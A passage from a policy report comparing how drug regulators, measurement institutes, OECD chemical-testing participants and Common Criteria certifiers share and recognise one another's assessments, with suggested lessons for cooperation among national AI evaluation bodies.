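Outside the EU, most drug regulators have no common court or commission that can settle their disagreements. They use one another's work, but each makes its own decision. In some arrangements, well-staffed agencies divide an assessment between them, while in others a poor country's regulator receives a finished one. The AI Network's members could copy these arrangements more easily than the EU's system of lead assessors, because no government has to give up the power to decide.

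### The Access Consortium

The Access Consortium links the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Members began sharing assessments of new drugs in April 2018, when Canada and Australia divided the work in a pilot while Singapore and Switzerland observed, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*.

To apply for approval of a drug, a company submits a file in five modules. Module 1 holds national paperwork, such as the label, and Module 2 holds summaries. Module 3 covers manufacturing and quality, Module 4 covers laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 covers clinical trials. If a company wants to sell a new asthma drug in Australia, Canada and Singapore, it sends all three agencies the same data for Modules 2 to 5. Under the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), last updated in June 2025, one agency could assess Module 3,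 another Module 4 and the third Module 5. The agencies allocate these modules according to their operational needs, and each handles its own Module 1.

Each agency writes its report under its own national guidelines. The other two review the report, look at the underlying data where they need to, and add any checks their own rules require. The agencies then send the company a single list of questions, with a letter marking any question from only one country. The table gives the target times, counted from the day the agencies accept the application.

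| Step | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Each agency assesses its modules | 90 |
| The other agencies review the reports | 25 |
| The agencies finish the reports and the list of questions | 5 |
| The company answers | 30 or 60 |
| The agencies assess the answers | 25 |
| The other agencies review these assessments | 15 |
| The agencies finish the reports | 5 |
| If needed, the company answers a second list | 15 |
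| If needed, the agencies assess the second answers | 15 |

The shared stage therefore takes between 195 and 255 days, and the agencies have at most 180 of those days. After that, each agency completes its national steps and makes its own decision. If Canada refuses the asthma drug, Australia and Singapore can still approve it. An agency that can't resolve a disagreement with its partners can ask for more information and do further review itself.

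Suppose that each of Modules 3, 4 and 5 takes three staff-months to assess, and that reviewing another agency's assessment takes half a staff-month. Three agencies working separately would spend 27 staff-months. If each agency assessed one module and reviewed the other two assessments, they would spend nine staff-months on assessments and three on reviews, or 12 in all, plus the time it takes to coordinate. However, only one team would read each module in full, compared with two in the EU.

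Companies have made only modest use of the procedure. By June 2023 it had led to 25 approved applications, about five a year since the pilot, and the first two applications to all five agencies won approval in 2022–23, according to ACRP's *The Evolution of Access* (2024). The rules exclude applications for provisional approval. They also require a company to apply to at least two agencies at about the same time, which doesn't suit companies that prefer to enter a large market first.

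### Project Orbis

The American FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 to review cancer drugs alongside foreign regulators. Australia and Canada took part in the first review, and the partners now also include Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. FDA's *Project Orbis* explains that patients in some countries wait a long time for a drug because companies apply there late. The project therefore tries to shorten both the wait before companies apply and the review itself.

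A company that wants to take part gives the FDA a plan of where and when it will apply. For each partner agency, it also signs a separate letter that authorises the FDA to exchange information about the named drug with that agency. The FDA and its partners can then discuss the application while they review it. In other cases, the partners receive the FDA's written review after the FDA has finished.

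A partner regulator such as Switzerland's may save a good deal of work by reading the FDA's analysis of a trial, but it still applies its own law and can refuse a drug that the FDA has approved. The approvals may also come months apart. The FDA's *International Regulatory Collaboration*, a 2023 slide deck, lists practical difficulties, including meetings across many time zones, translation, and national deadlines that start and end on different days.

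The Access agencies divide an application among themselves, whereas Project Orbis depends on one large agency, the FDA, to coordinate all the reviews. This makes it easier for a small partner to join. It also gives the FDA much more influence over which drugs the partners review together, and means that the partners would lose most of the benefit if the FDA withdrew.

### The WHO's collaborative procedure

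Many countries have too few assessors to examine even part of a complex application. The World Health Organization (WHO) "prequalifies" certain medicines that international agencies buy, which means it checks their quality, safety and efficacy. But a prequalified medicine still needs approval in each country, so without further help a small regulator would have to repeat the assessment or approve the medicine largely on trust.

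Under the WHO's collaborative procedure, a company that wants to sell a prequalified malaria drug in, say, Zambia applies to the Zambian regulator with the same technical data that the WHO has approved. If the regulator agrees to use the procedure, the WHO shares the full results of its assessment, factory inspections and product tests on a secure platform. Only officials the regulator has designated can open these reports, and they must keep them confidential. The regulator then has 90 days to decide whether to register the drug, according to the WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*.

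The WHO also publishes reports on these medicines, but it removes confidential information first. WHO (2018) explains that regulators need the complete reports to be sure of a medicine's quality and of what the inspectors found. The WHO doesn't charge for the procedure, but the company pays the usual national fees.

Once the Zambian regulator has the reports, it can accept the WHO's conclusion, confirm that the product is the same one, or organise a second review and its own inspections. It can also reach a different conclusion if it gives reasons, according to slides by WHO (2017). A regulator with two assessors might only check that the factory, ingredients and label match, while one with ten might also examine whether the drug stays stable in the local heat.

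A parallel route covers medicines that a strong national regulator has already approved. In its guideline for this route, WHO (2018) recognises these regulators' evaluations because the regulators apply standards similar to its own. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* gives the general target as 90 working days, or about 18 weeks.

### ZaZiBoNa

In southern Africa, regulators with limited staff assess medicines together. Their scheme, ZaZiBoNa, takes its name from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which started it in 2013. Before that, the region's regulators worked separately, although they all had long queues of applications, staff turnover, and too few people who could assess certain types of product.

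A company submits its application to several participating countries and consents to a joint review. Assessors from different regulators then examine the data, meet to discuss their findings and agree on a recommendation. Each country uses the recommendation to make its own decision. In the scheme's first ten years, the regulators held 44 joint sessions and assessed more than 350 products, according to the Southern African Development Community (SADC, 2024). Nine countries were active members by then.

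If every company had applied in all nine countries, these joint reviews could have replaced about 3,150 national ones. The real number is certainly lower, because companies choose where to apply. Johannes Gaeseb, who led Namibia's regulator when the scheme began, said it had reduced the regulators' workload, built up their abilities and shortened approval times. Gaeseb is well placed to know, but also helped found the scheme.

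ZaZiBoNa isn't a legal authority, so it depends on the national offices for much of the administration. Its median time to a recommendation was shorter than the time the participating countries' own procedures took. Final approval could still take long, and a joint assessment saves patients little time if the national office is slow to act on it. Companies also found it hard to get clear information about each country's requirements.

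### How the WHO grades regulators

A regulator that wants to rely on another needs to know whether the other is competent. For many years, international buyers of medicines used a rough test: they treated a regulator as "stringent" if it belonged to the international council that harmonises technical requirements for drugs, or had joined by a certain date. This favoured countries that had joined early, regardless of the current quality of their work.

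The WHO is replacing this test with an evaluation of what each regulator does. The WHO first gives the regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist, and at level 2, the regulator performs part of the essential work. At level 3, the system is stable and works well, and at level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving. According to the draft second edition of the policy in WHO (2021), an estimated two in three national regulators were still below level 3 in 2025.

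A regulator at level 3 or above can apply to become a WHO-listed authority, one that others may rely on. The WHO then examines the regulator's work over time, because good laws and procedures don't guarantee good decisions. The regulator can apply for a single type of product or a single function, such as overseeing clinical trials or inspecting factories, and must meet the level 4 requirements for that listing. A regulator could earn a listing for inspections even if its assessment of new vaccines was weak.

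A WHO listing can cover only some of an agency's functions, and these can differ between medicines and vaccines. Austria is listed for seven functions for medicines and for eight for vaccines, where the extra function is checking individual batches before release (WHO, 2025). South Korea's listing first covered only some functions, and the WHO later extended it to all of them, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. PAHO counted 39 listed agencies in August 2025, many of them European agencies that the WHO had listed together in May 2024.

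A first listing lasts five years. After renewal, the WHO monitors the regulator continuously, and it can remove a listing and publish the reasons. Devex reported that the scheme began with no listed authorities and a transitional list of 56 countries, which have until 31 March 2027 to complete their evaluation. An independent group of experts now advises the WHO on whether its evaluators' findings support each recognition, according to a WHO press release on WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3, joining Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

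### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate regulators across the continent. African Union leaders adopted its treaty in 2019, and the agency has been operating in Kigali, Rwanda, since October 2025. Nigeria became the 34th of the Union's 55 members to ratify the treaty (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026). The agency inaugurated its technical committees only on 26 October 2026 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). A day later it opened a centre to identify gaps in regulators' skills and coordinate their training (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali*, 2026).

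Delese Mimi Darko, director general of the African Medicines Agency, described its plans in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026). The agency will concentrate on vaccines, complex products and medicines important to public health, such as those for malaria, and leave paracetamol to national regulators. African regulators at WHO maturity level 3 will do most of the early assessments. The agency will also use regulators that the WHO hasn't fully assessed but that have expertise in, for example, inspections.

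Darko argues that Africa has plenty of expertise but distributes and coordinates it badly. This is plausible, since Darko says many of the people who assess medicines for WHO prequalification come from Africa. But the agency can support only countries that have ratified the treaty, and South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger regulators, hadn't done so by July 2026. The agency also hasn't published a detailed breakdown of its budget, staff or long-term income. The Pharma Letter's *Africa's drug regulator* (2026) reports that part of the agency's early support came from outside the continent, including money from the EU's medicines agency.

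### Approval times and uptake

The most favourable figures are for the WHO's procedure. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median time to national approval at 90 days with the procedure, compared with about two years without it. The two-year figure is a conservative estimate, so the comparison is only rough, but even if the ordinary route took one year, the procedure would be about four times as fast.

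The route for medicines that strong regulators have already approved has often taken longer than its 90-day target. From 2021 to 2025, the yearly median time to approval ranged from 76 to 131 working days, although the fastest approval took only five. These times include the days that companies spent answering questions, so the regulators may often have met the target themselves. The route opened in 2015 and was little used in its early years, when it produced 59 approvals of 16 medicines in 23 countries, on average fewer than four countries per medicine. Rethink Priorities also describes the WHO procedure as having limited use, mainly for medicines.

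Companies and regulators chose which applications went through the faster route, which weakens all of these comparisons. A company is more likely to choose that route for a drug with a complete file and a large market. According to MHRA's *Project Orbis*, the programme is designed to select promising cancer drugs that may have advantages over existing treatments. A regulator would probably hurry those drugs anyway. The countries that agree to a 90-day limit may also be better organised than those that don't.

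A fairer test would randomly assign half of a set of similar, eligible applications to the procedure. Regulators would be reluctant to delay a useful drug for this, but they could randomise the order in which they introduce the procedure for different types of medicine. Until then, the reported savings are good evidence that regulators can decide quickly with shared reports, but weaker evidence of how much time the reports save.

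Speed also doesn't measure quality, since a regulator could meet every deadline by approving whatever the WHO sent without checking it. To measure quality, researchers would have to compare how often regulators later withdrew medicines or added serious warnings under each route. These events are rare, so researchers would need many approvals to find a difference.

### Copied errors

If twenty countries rely on one assessment, a mistake in it can reach all twenty. The classic warning is thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in many other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it in the United States because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. By the time the makers withdrew it in Germany in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. If the United States had simply accepted the German or British position,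 many more American children would have been harmed.

However, a poor country that doesn't rely on another regulator often has to use a weaker assessment of its own. Suppose a strong agency misses a serious fault in 2% of faulty drugs, and each of twenty small regulators, working independently, misses it in 10%. On average, two of the twenty would approve a given faulty drug if they worked alone, and 0.4 would if they all relied on the strong agency. But the strong agency's rare mistakes would then affect every country at once, and no other regulator would be checking the drugs independently.

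Regulators that rely on others can reduce this danger by using some of the time they save for checks. They can repeat the analysis of the main trial for a few drugs a year, as a small AI body might repeat a sample of another's tests. They also have to monitor drugs after approval. Darko points out that a medicine approved in Kigali ends up in countries such as Nigeria or South Africa, where the local regulator must check that the product that arrives is the one that was approved.

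### Different patients and different judgements

A strong regulator asks whether a drug is good for its own patients, so it may assume that hospitals have brain scanners, pharmacies have refrigerators and people can see a doctor every month. It may also give little attention to diseases that are rare at home. Project Orbis covers only cancer, so it cannot help a regulator review malaria drugs, even if those are its most urgent applications. One remedy is to involve the receiving countries earlier. For example, the EU's medicines agency can assess a medicine for use outside the EU with experts from the WHO and from regulators in the countries concerned.

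Even regulators with similar patients can disagree. Lecanemab is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. In its main trial, with about 1,800 participants, it slowed decline by an average of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, but it also caused brain swelling or bleeding in some participants. Britain's regulator approved the drug in August 2024 for patients who didn't carry two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. That October, Australia's regulator refused to register it, judging that the benefit didn't outweigh the harm. About a year later, it approved the drug for a restricted group of patients.

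The EU's committee recommended against approving lecanemab in July 2024 but, after a re-examination, recommended approving it that November for a restricted group of patients.

These regulators disagreed about whether a small average benefit was worth a serious risk to some patients, not about what happened in the trial. Britain and Australia, both members of the Access Consortium, could have exchanged every table and report on lecanemab without settling that question. The case is a good argument for the rule that each Access agency decides separately. It also suggests that a regulator that relies on others needs at least a few people who can weigh benefits against risks, even if it has no one to recalculate the statistics.

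### Loss of skills

A regulator that relies on other regulators' finished assessments for years may lose the ability to produce its own. Its best assessors may leave for more interesting work, and the government may decide it doesn't need them. The Access Consortium has a milder version of this problem. An agency that always assessed Module 3, which covers drug quality, would lose practice with clinical trials, and the procedure doesn't require agencies to rotate modules.

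Under the WHO's listing rules, a listed authority may rely on others for particular tasks, but it can't rely on them entirely instead of doing its own work in the areas its listing covers. This protects the skills of the agencies that others depend on. It does less to protect skills at regulators at level 1 or 2, because they have no listing to lose.

Joint assessment is probably a better way to build skills in those countries, because junior assessors work through a real application beside experienced ones. Mozambique, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe all take part in ZaZiBoNa and have reached level 3. They may have done so for other reasons, including direct help from the WHO, but sharing work doesn't appear to have weakened them.

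### What AI evaluation bodies could copy

AI evaluation bodies could adopt the Access Consortium's division of work without a change in the law. One body could test a new model's ability to hack, another its ability to help with biological weapons, and a third the strength of its safeguards. Each would then review the others' reports and test logs, and the developer would receive one list of questions. The three would have to make sure they were testing the same version of the model with its safeguards in the same state, just as drug regulators have to make sure they are assessing the same file.

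They would need to work much faster, though, because the full Access procedure can take more than seven months. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so by the time an assessment was finished, anybody might already be able to download a model with the same abilities.

AI evaluation bodies could also use an authorisation letter like the one in Project Orbis, in which a developer names the model and allows the British institute to share its findings with the Australian one. This would address the worry that a developer might stop cooperating if its secrets were shared without its consent. The WHO's secure platform and short list of authorised readers would help with the same problem.

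A grading scheme that lists regulators function by function suits AI bodies because their abilities are so uneven. Kenya's staff have checked automated judges in Kiswahili, and a partner could rely on them for that even if they cannot run a hacking test. The grades would have to expire sooner than the WHO's five years, since a team that was good at testing chatbots in 2024 may not know how to test agents today. The scheme would also need a body that pays for the evaluations and that all sides trust, and the Network has no equivalent of the WHO.

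Small AI bodies could hold joint sessions like ZaZiBoNa's even without a developer's help. For example, assessors from several countries could download an open-weight model, run it on one shared computer, read the transcripts together and write a single report. Each government would then decide what advice to give its banks or hospitals.

The drug schemes' power over companies is harder for AI evaluation bodies to reproduce. A company signs the Orbis letter, sends identical files to five agencies and answers their questions within weeks because it can't sell the drug in a country until that country's regulator approves it. Even Zambia's small regulator has this power, and a shared assessment makes its approval quicker and cheaper to obtain. An AI developer can usually offer its model in Zambia without approval. It might still cooperate to avoid ten separate sets of requests, or to have faults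 found before release, but a small country has no approval to offer in return.

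## How measurement institutes and chemical laboratories get their results accepted abroad

National measurement institutes maintain their countries' standards for mass, voltage, temperature and other quantities, and calibrate other laboratories' instruments against them. Like most AI evaluation bodies, they do not approve products. NIST, which houses the American AI testing center, is the national measurement institute of the United States. If a Mexican company sells precision weights to a German one, the buyer needs to know that the Mexican and German institutes agree on what a kilogram is. Otherwise, a German laboratory has to measure the weights again.

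In October 1999 the directors of national measurement institutes began signing an arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) contains the text with a revised technical supplement. Signatories recognise how closely one another's measurement standards agree, and most also accept one another's certificates. The arrangement isn't a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It covers only the institutes, so a food regulator in a signatory's country may still refuse a foreign certificate. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements.

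In November 2026 the arrangement had 262 participants, according to *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which works under the committee's authority. BIPM's public database held 26,448 measurement capabilities and the results of 1,290 key comparisons.

### Ten institutes measure a kilogram

In a key comparison, several institutes measure the same quantity to see how far apart their results are. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes one with ten participants. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any institute with the right equipment can determine the kilogram independently. Canada, the United States and four other participants used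 a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, and China used a related instrument. Germany, Japan and Taiwan used a sphere of very pure silicon and calculated its mass from the number of atoms in it.

Each institute used its method to measure one or two 1 kg weights, then sent them to BIPM, which compared them all with its own working standards. The institutes also checked their weights before and after the trip, and 15 of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 micrograms, or one part in 100 million.

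BIPM then calculated a reference value as the weighted mean Σ(*x*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*u*ᵢ²), where *x*ᵢ is an institute's result and *u*ᵢ its standard uncertainty. A result with half the uncertainty of another therefore gets four times the weight. Canada, Germany and the United States each had between 20% and 30% of the total weight. The published report gives each institute's deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation.

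China sent two weights, and the results for them differed by 195 micrograms. The Chinese institute found no fault in its work and BIPM couldn't identify the cause either, so they agreed to leave one weight out, though the report still includes its result. Taiwan's result didn't count towards the reference value because Taiwan is an associate rather than a full member, but the report gives its deviation too. An institute can therefore find out how it compares with the others without helping to set the reference value.

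The reference value is a convention as well as an estimate. According to the arrangement's text, it is normally close to the true value, but an individual participant's result may be closer.

### The normalised difference

To decide whether two laboratories disagree, it isn't enough to look at the gap between their results. A gap of 0.05 mg is alarming if both claim to be accurate to 0.01 mg, and unremarkable if both claim 0.1 mg. The normalised difference takes this into account:

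*E* = |*a* − *b*| / √(*U*ₐ² + *U*ᵦ²)

Here *a* and *b* are the two results, and *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is about twice the standard uncertainty, and a laboratory expects the true value to lie within that distance of its result about 95% of the time. The squared uncertainties are added because independent errors partly cancel. *Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison* (2010) sets this out for pairs of measurement standards.

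In the 2021 round of the kilogram comparison, for example, BIPM recorded Canada's result as 0.0038 mg above its own working standards and Germany's as 0.0463 mg below them. The expanded uncertainties were 0.0224 mg and 0.0284 mg respectively. The results differed by 0.0501 mg and the combined uncertainty was 0.0362 mg, so *E*, the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, was about 1.4.

If both institutes had estimated their uncertainties correctly and their errors were independent, *E* would exceed 1 only about 5% of the time. A higher value therefore suggests that at least one of them has made an error it doesn't know about or has overstated its accuracy, but doesn't show which one. Frahm and Wright, in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, describe a limit of 1 as the most common criterion for judging a laboratory's results.

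One value above 1 can still be bad luck. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would exceed the limit by chance even if everyone had done perfect work. But Canada and Germany disagreed in two rounds in a row, and in the same direction:

| Round | Gap between Canada and Germany | Combined expanded uncertainty | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.037 mg | 0.034 mg | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 0.050 mg | 0.036 mg | 1.4 |
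| 2024 | 0.028 mg | 0.036 mg | 0.8 |

The gap narrowed in 2024 mainly because Germany's result rose by about 0.028 mg, while Canada's rose by 0.006 mg. This makes an error in Germany's 2021 result somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it, since the change is within the German uncertainties.

The test checks a laboratory's claim about its accuracy more than the accuracy itself. In 2021, France's result was the furthest from the reference value, at 0.063 mg, but it was consistent with that value because France had claimed an uncertainty of 0.216 mg. Canada's result was only 0.019 mg away, but this was more than the 0.017 mg uncertainty of the deviation. A laboratory with mediocre equipment can therefore pass if its claims are cautious, while an excellent one that is slightly overconfident fails. This helps small institutes, because they can earn recognition for modest work if they describe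 it honestly.

Someone who sees only an average can also miss a disagreement between the institutes behind it. The 2021 results passed the usual test of overall consistency, although the two most precise institutes disagreed and together had 71% of the weight in the reference value. BIPM called this problematic.

While the institutes look for the cause of such gaps, customers still need them all to use the same kilogram. In 2017 the responsible committee therefore asked institutes to base their calibrations on an agreed "consensus value", which it recalculates after each comparison. BIPM says this will continue until the institutes' own results agree within their stated uncertainties. This lets a factory in Canada and one in Germany work to the same kilogram even when their national institutes' experiments don't quite agree.

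A low *E* can mislead too, because two laboratories that share a source of error can agree and both be wrong. Taiwan's institute measured only the surface layer of its silicon sphere and took the volume and most other properties from German measurements. Its agreement with Germany is therefore weaker evidence that the results are correct than agreement between Germany and Canada, whose methods have little in common.

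### How small institutes take part

World comparisons are normally open only to the laboratories with the most expertise, and few countries can afford a Kibble balance. Other institutes join comparisons in their own region, and at least one participant in each has also taken part in the corresponding world comparison, which links the two.

Suppose Mexico's result for 1 kg was 0.03 mg above the world reference value, and Costa Rica's was 0.05 mg below Mexico's in a regional comparison. Costa Rica is then 0.02 mg below the world reference value, although it did not take part in the world comparison. If the first two differences have independent uncertainties of 0.03 mg and 0.04 mg, the 0.02 mg difference has an uncertainty of √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05 mg. *Linking SIM Mass Comparisons to the KCRV on 1 kg* (Becerra, 2007) reports links of this kind for institutes across the Americas.

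A regional result has the same formal status as one from a world comparison, but the extra step makes it less precise, and any mistake by the linking institute affects everyone linked through it. The arrangement therefore calls for regions to include enough linking institutes to provide a check. A regional comparison can involve as few as two countries. In November 2026, BIPM published one between Italy and Portugal on instruments for measuring the density of liquids.

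An institute doesn't have to own the most accurate equipment, either. In 2025 BIPM calibrated 54 electrical resistance standards for 13 institutes, including those of Costa Rica, Estonia and Tunisia, which can then use them to calibrate their customers' instruments. But other institutes don't have to recognise a standard until its owner has done well in a comparison, because having an accurate standard doesn't show that an institute can measure accurately with it.

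### Reviewing one capability at a time

Under the arrangement, an institute claims particular capabilities, such as measuring mass over a certain range with a certain uncertainty, and is not rated as a whole. Each claim covers one measured quantity, which is narrower than the WHO's listing of drug regulators, which covers whole functions such as inspection.

BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) describes how other institutes review a claim. If Uzbekistan's institute wants recognition for measuring frequency, experts from its regional organisation first examine the evidence. Comparison results are the best evidence, but publications and reports from visiting experts can also count. The regional organisation also confirms that the institute's quality system covers the claim. Other regions then review the claim, and a region that misses its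 deadline loses its right to review. If the reviewing regions ask for changes, they vote on the revised claim, and a single vote against blocks it. BIPM publishes successful claims, as it did for two Uzbek frequency capabilities in November 2026.

To keep its recognition, an institute must have its quality system fully reviewed at least every five years, according to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). If a later comparison reveals a significant deviation that the institute can't resolve, the institute has to withdraw the affected capability or claim a larger uncertainty for it. The institute stays in the arrangement, and its other capabilities are unaffected.

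The reviews take a lot of work because there are more than 26,000 capabilities. In 2026, BIPM published the agenda of a group responsible for temperature measurement, which included "difficulties and delays" in the reviews over the previous two years. The group also planned to discuss having fewer categories and claims. AI evaluation bodies would also have to choose between many narrow claims, which are easier to check, and fewer broad ones.

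Most customers use commercial or public laboratories rather than a national institute to test water, food or machine parts, and these laboratories need a way to show that they are competent. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods and lists the tests it can do. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a customer in one country can trust a laboratory accredited in another. Since 1 January 2026 the international organisation for this work has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which combines the older organisations ILAC and IAF. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". However, accreditation shows only that a laboratory can do a test properly, and a competent laboratory can still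 make a mistake.

### The OECD's system for chemical safety data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a stronger system for chemicals. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that companies make and sell many of the same chemicals in several member countries. If each country had its own testing rules, companies would have to repeat tests and governments would have to repeat assessments.

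Under the system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a laboratory that wants its results accepted abroad has to follow the OECD's guideline for the test. To test whether a chemical is poisonous to fish, for example, the laboratory keeps groups of fish in water with different concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours, counts the deaths, and estimates the concentration that kills half the fish. The guideline also covers matters such as the choice of fish and the quality of the water, so laboratories in Japan and Spain do essentially the same experiment.

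The laboratory also has to follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which require it to write a plan before the study, put one person in charge, keep the raw data, and have staff outside the study check the work. These rules are largely a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had invented some of its safety data.

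Governments enforce the rules by inspecting laboratories and auditing finished studies. Teams from other countries evaluate each government's inspection programme. A Spanish regulator that receives a Japanese study can therefore rely on the Japanese inspectors instead of visiting the laboratory itself. If it has doubts about the study, it can ask them to investigate.

According to the OECD, regulators in the other participating countries must accept data from a laboratory that has met these conditions. This duty comes from a 1981 decision that binds the member countries, whereas the measurement institutes' arrangement has no legal force. Each country still decides which tests it requires, what the results mean and whether to allow a chemical.

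Suppose the fish test gives a lethal concentration of 10 mg per litre, and two countries divide this by 1,000 to get a safe level of 0.01 mg per litre. One has large rivers and good sewage treatment, so it expects a concentration of 0.002 mg per litre. The other has small rivers that often run low, so it expects 0.05 mg per litre. Both can accept the same test result, and the first can still allow the chemical while the second restricts it.

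Common rules for data can also give some evidence too much influence. Academic laboratories often don't follow good laboratory practice, because it is expensive and they study newer questions. Some scientists have argued that regulators therefore gave too little weight to academic research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Regulators who must accept standard data can still consider other studies, but the duty may make those studies easier to ignore.

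### What the OECD system saves

*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the OECD's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Mutual Acceptance of Data is a major source of these savings, but the figure covers the whole programme, which also includes common formats and shared assessments. According to the OECD's summary of the report, net savings were 75% higher than in the previous estimate, from 2010.

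The calculation compares the cost of the work the programme saves companies and governments with the cost of running it. The OECD's 2010 estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was a net saving of about €177 million a year, after subtracting what countries spent on taking part and the OECD's own staff costs. The estimate left out benefits that the OECD couldn't put a price on.

The saving is hard to estimate because countries have accepted one another's data for decades, so nobody can observe how many tests they would otherwise have made companies repeat. For example, if the tests for a new pesticide cost €10 million and three other countries would each have required a fifth of them to be repeated, the system would save €6 million. If they would have required only a tenth, it would save €3 million. The OECD also has an interest in showing that its programme is worthwhile. Still, the saving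 would be large even if it were half the estimate.

### How other countries join

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the data system since 1997. A country first becomes a provisional member and must accept data from the full participants while it sets up its own inspection programme. An OECD team then evaluates the programme. If the team is satisfied and the OECD approves, the other participants must accept the country's data in return. India, Singapore and South Africa have become full participants this way.

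The order favours existing participants, since a newcomer has to accept their data before they accept the newcomer's. But the newcomer still has a reason to seek acceptance, because its laboratories can sell tests to companies around the world once its data are accepted. An AI evaluation body in Kenya would have less to gain from the same terms, because there is no comparable market for government tests of AI models.

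### Stable objects and settled methods

AI evaluation bodies could likewise accept each other's test results and keep full authority over their own decisions, just as two countries can accept the same fish test and make different rules. They could also use regional links to compare results. If Singapore took part in a joint exercise with Britain and later ran the same tests with smaller Asian institutes, it could show how the smaller institutes' results compared with Britain's.

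However, chemists and measurement institutes have much easier objects to measure than AI evaluators do. A kilogram weight barely changes on its way to Paris, and the institute that sent it can check this when it returns. A developer, by contrast, can alter a closed model between two tests without telling the testers. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and their files are even more stable than a metal weight.

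Besides a stable object, a comparison needs participants to measure the same thing. The institutes in the kilogram comparison used different methods to find one true value. The three teams in the 2024 AI pilot tested the same open-weight model, but their different prompts meant that they were measuring different things. An average of their scores would be a poor reference value, because it would describe neither ordinary use nor the best the model could do. If evaluators put such scores into the formula for *E*, a value above 1 might mean only that the teams had used different prompts.

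The pace is different too. The institutes made most of their measurements for the latest kilogram comparison between September 2024 and February 2025, and the final report is dated December 2025. The delay does little harm because a kilogram measured in 2024 is still useful two years later. In that time, an AI model may have had several successors, and the tests may have become too easy. Software certifiers have a similar problem, since an update can change a product after they have approved it.

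AI evaluation bodies could start with the parts of their work that change least. Several bodies could score the same set of saved answers and compare their results, because the answers stay the same even when a developer changes the model. They could also agree on one fixed way to run a test on an open-weight model, and use it only to check whether they can reproduce each other's results. Estimating what a skilled attacker could get out of a new model is much harder to standardise, because attackers don't have to follow a set procedure.

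## How governments recognise one another's software security certificates

A government can rarely check for itself whether a router it buys is secure, and the maker won't open its designs to every customer. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), half of the 36 participating countries issue security certificates that all 36 accept. The Common Criteria are an international standard for describing and testing the security of IT products, from office printers to the chips in bank cards. By 24 August 2026, the research project sec-certs had collected 6,788 certificates, most of which had expired.

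### From a claim to a certificate

Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell a router to the Australian and Ethiopian governments. It first writes a "security target", which lists the router's security functions and defines which parts of the router the certificate will cover. Much of the list can come from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The international group responsible for the profile for network devices, such as routers, includes people from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities (ND iTC, 2025).

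The company then hires a laboratory licensed by the Canadian certifier. Patel (2026) describes this work in *SoK*, drawing on experience as an evaluator in the United States. The laboratory's staff follow the company's instructions to set up the router in the exact configuration the certificate will cover, then run the prescribed tests for each claim. If the company claims that the router supports twelve encryption methods, the staff offer it one method at a time and may find that only nine work. They also present faulty credentials and check that the router rejects them for the right reason. Finally, they search public sources for known flaws and try to exploit any that might affect the router.

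The laboratory reports to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The Centre publishes the security target and a summary report, but the laboratory's detailed report stays confidential. Australia and Ethiopia then accept the certificate without repeating the tests. Because they never see most of the data, they are relying on the Canadian assessment of it. They still decide for themselves whether to buy the router, and the Centre states that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

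### Issuing and accepting members

The arrangement has two classes of member. Issuing members run a national certifier and also accept the others' certificates, while accepting members have no recognised certifier. An older list, the Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA*, has 18 issuing and 13 accepting members. The portal's *News and Events* reports that five more countries have since joined as accepting members, most recently Cyprus in August 2025, bringing the total to 18 of each.

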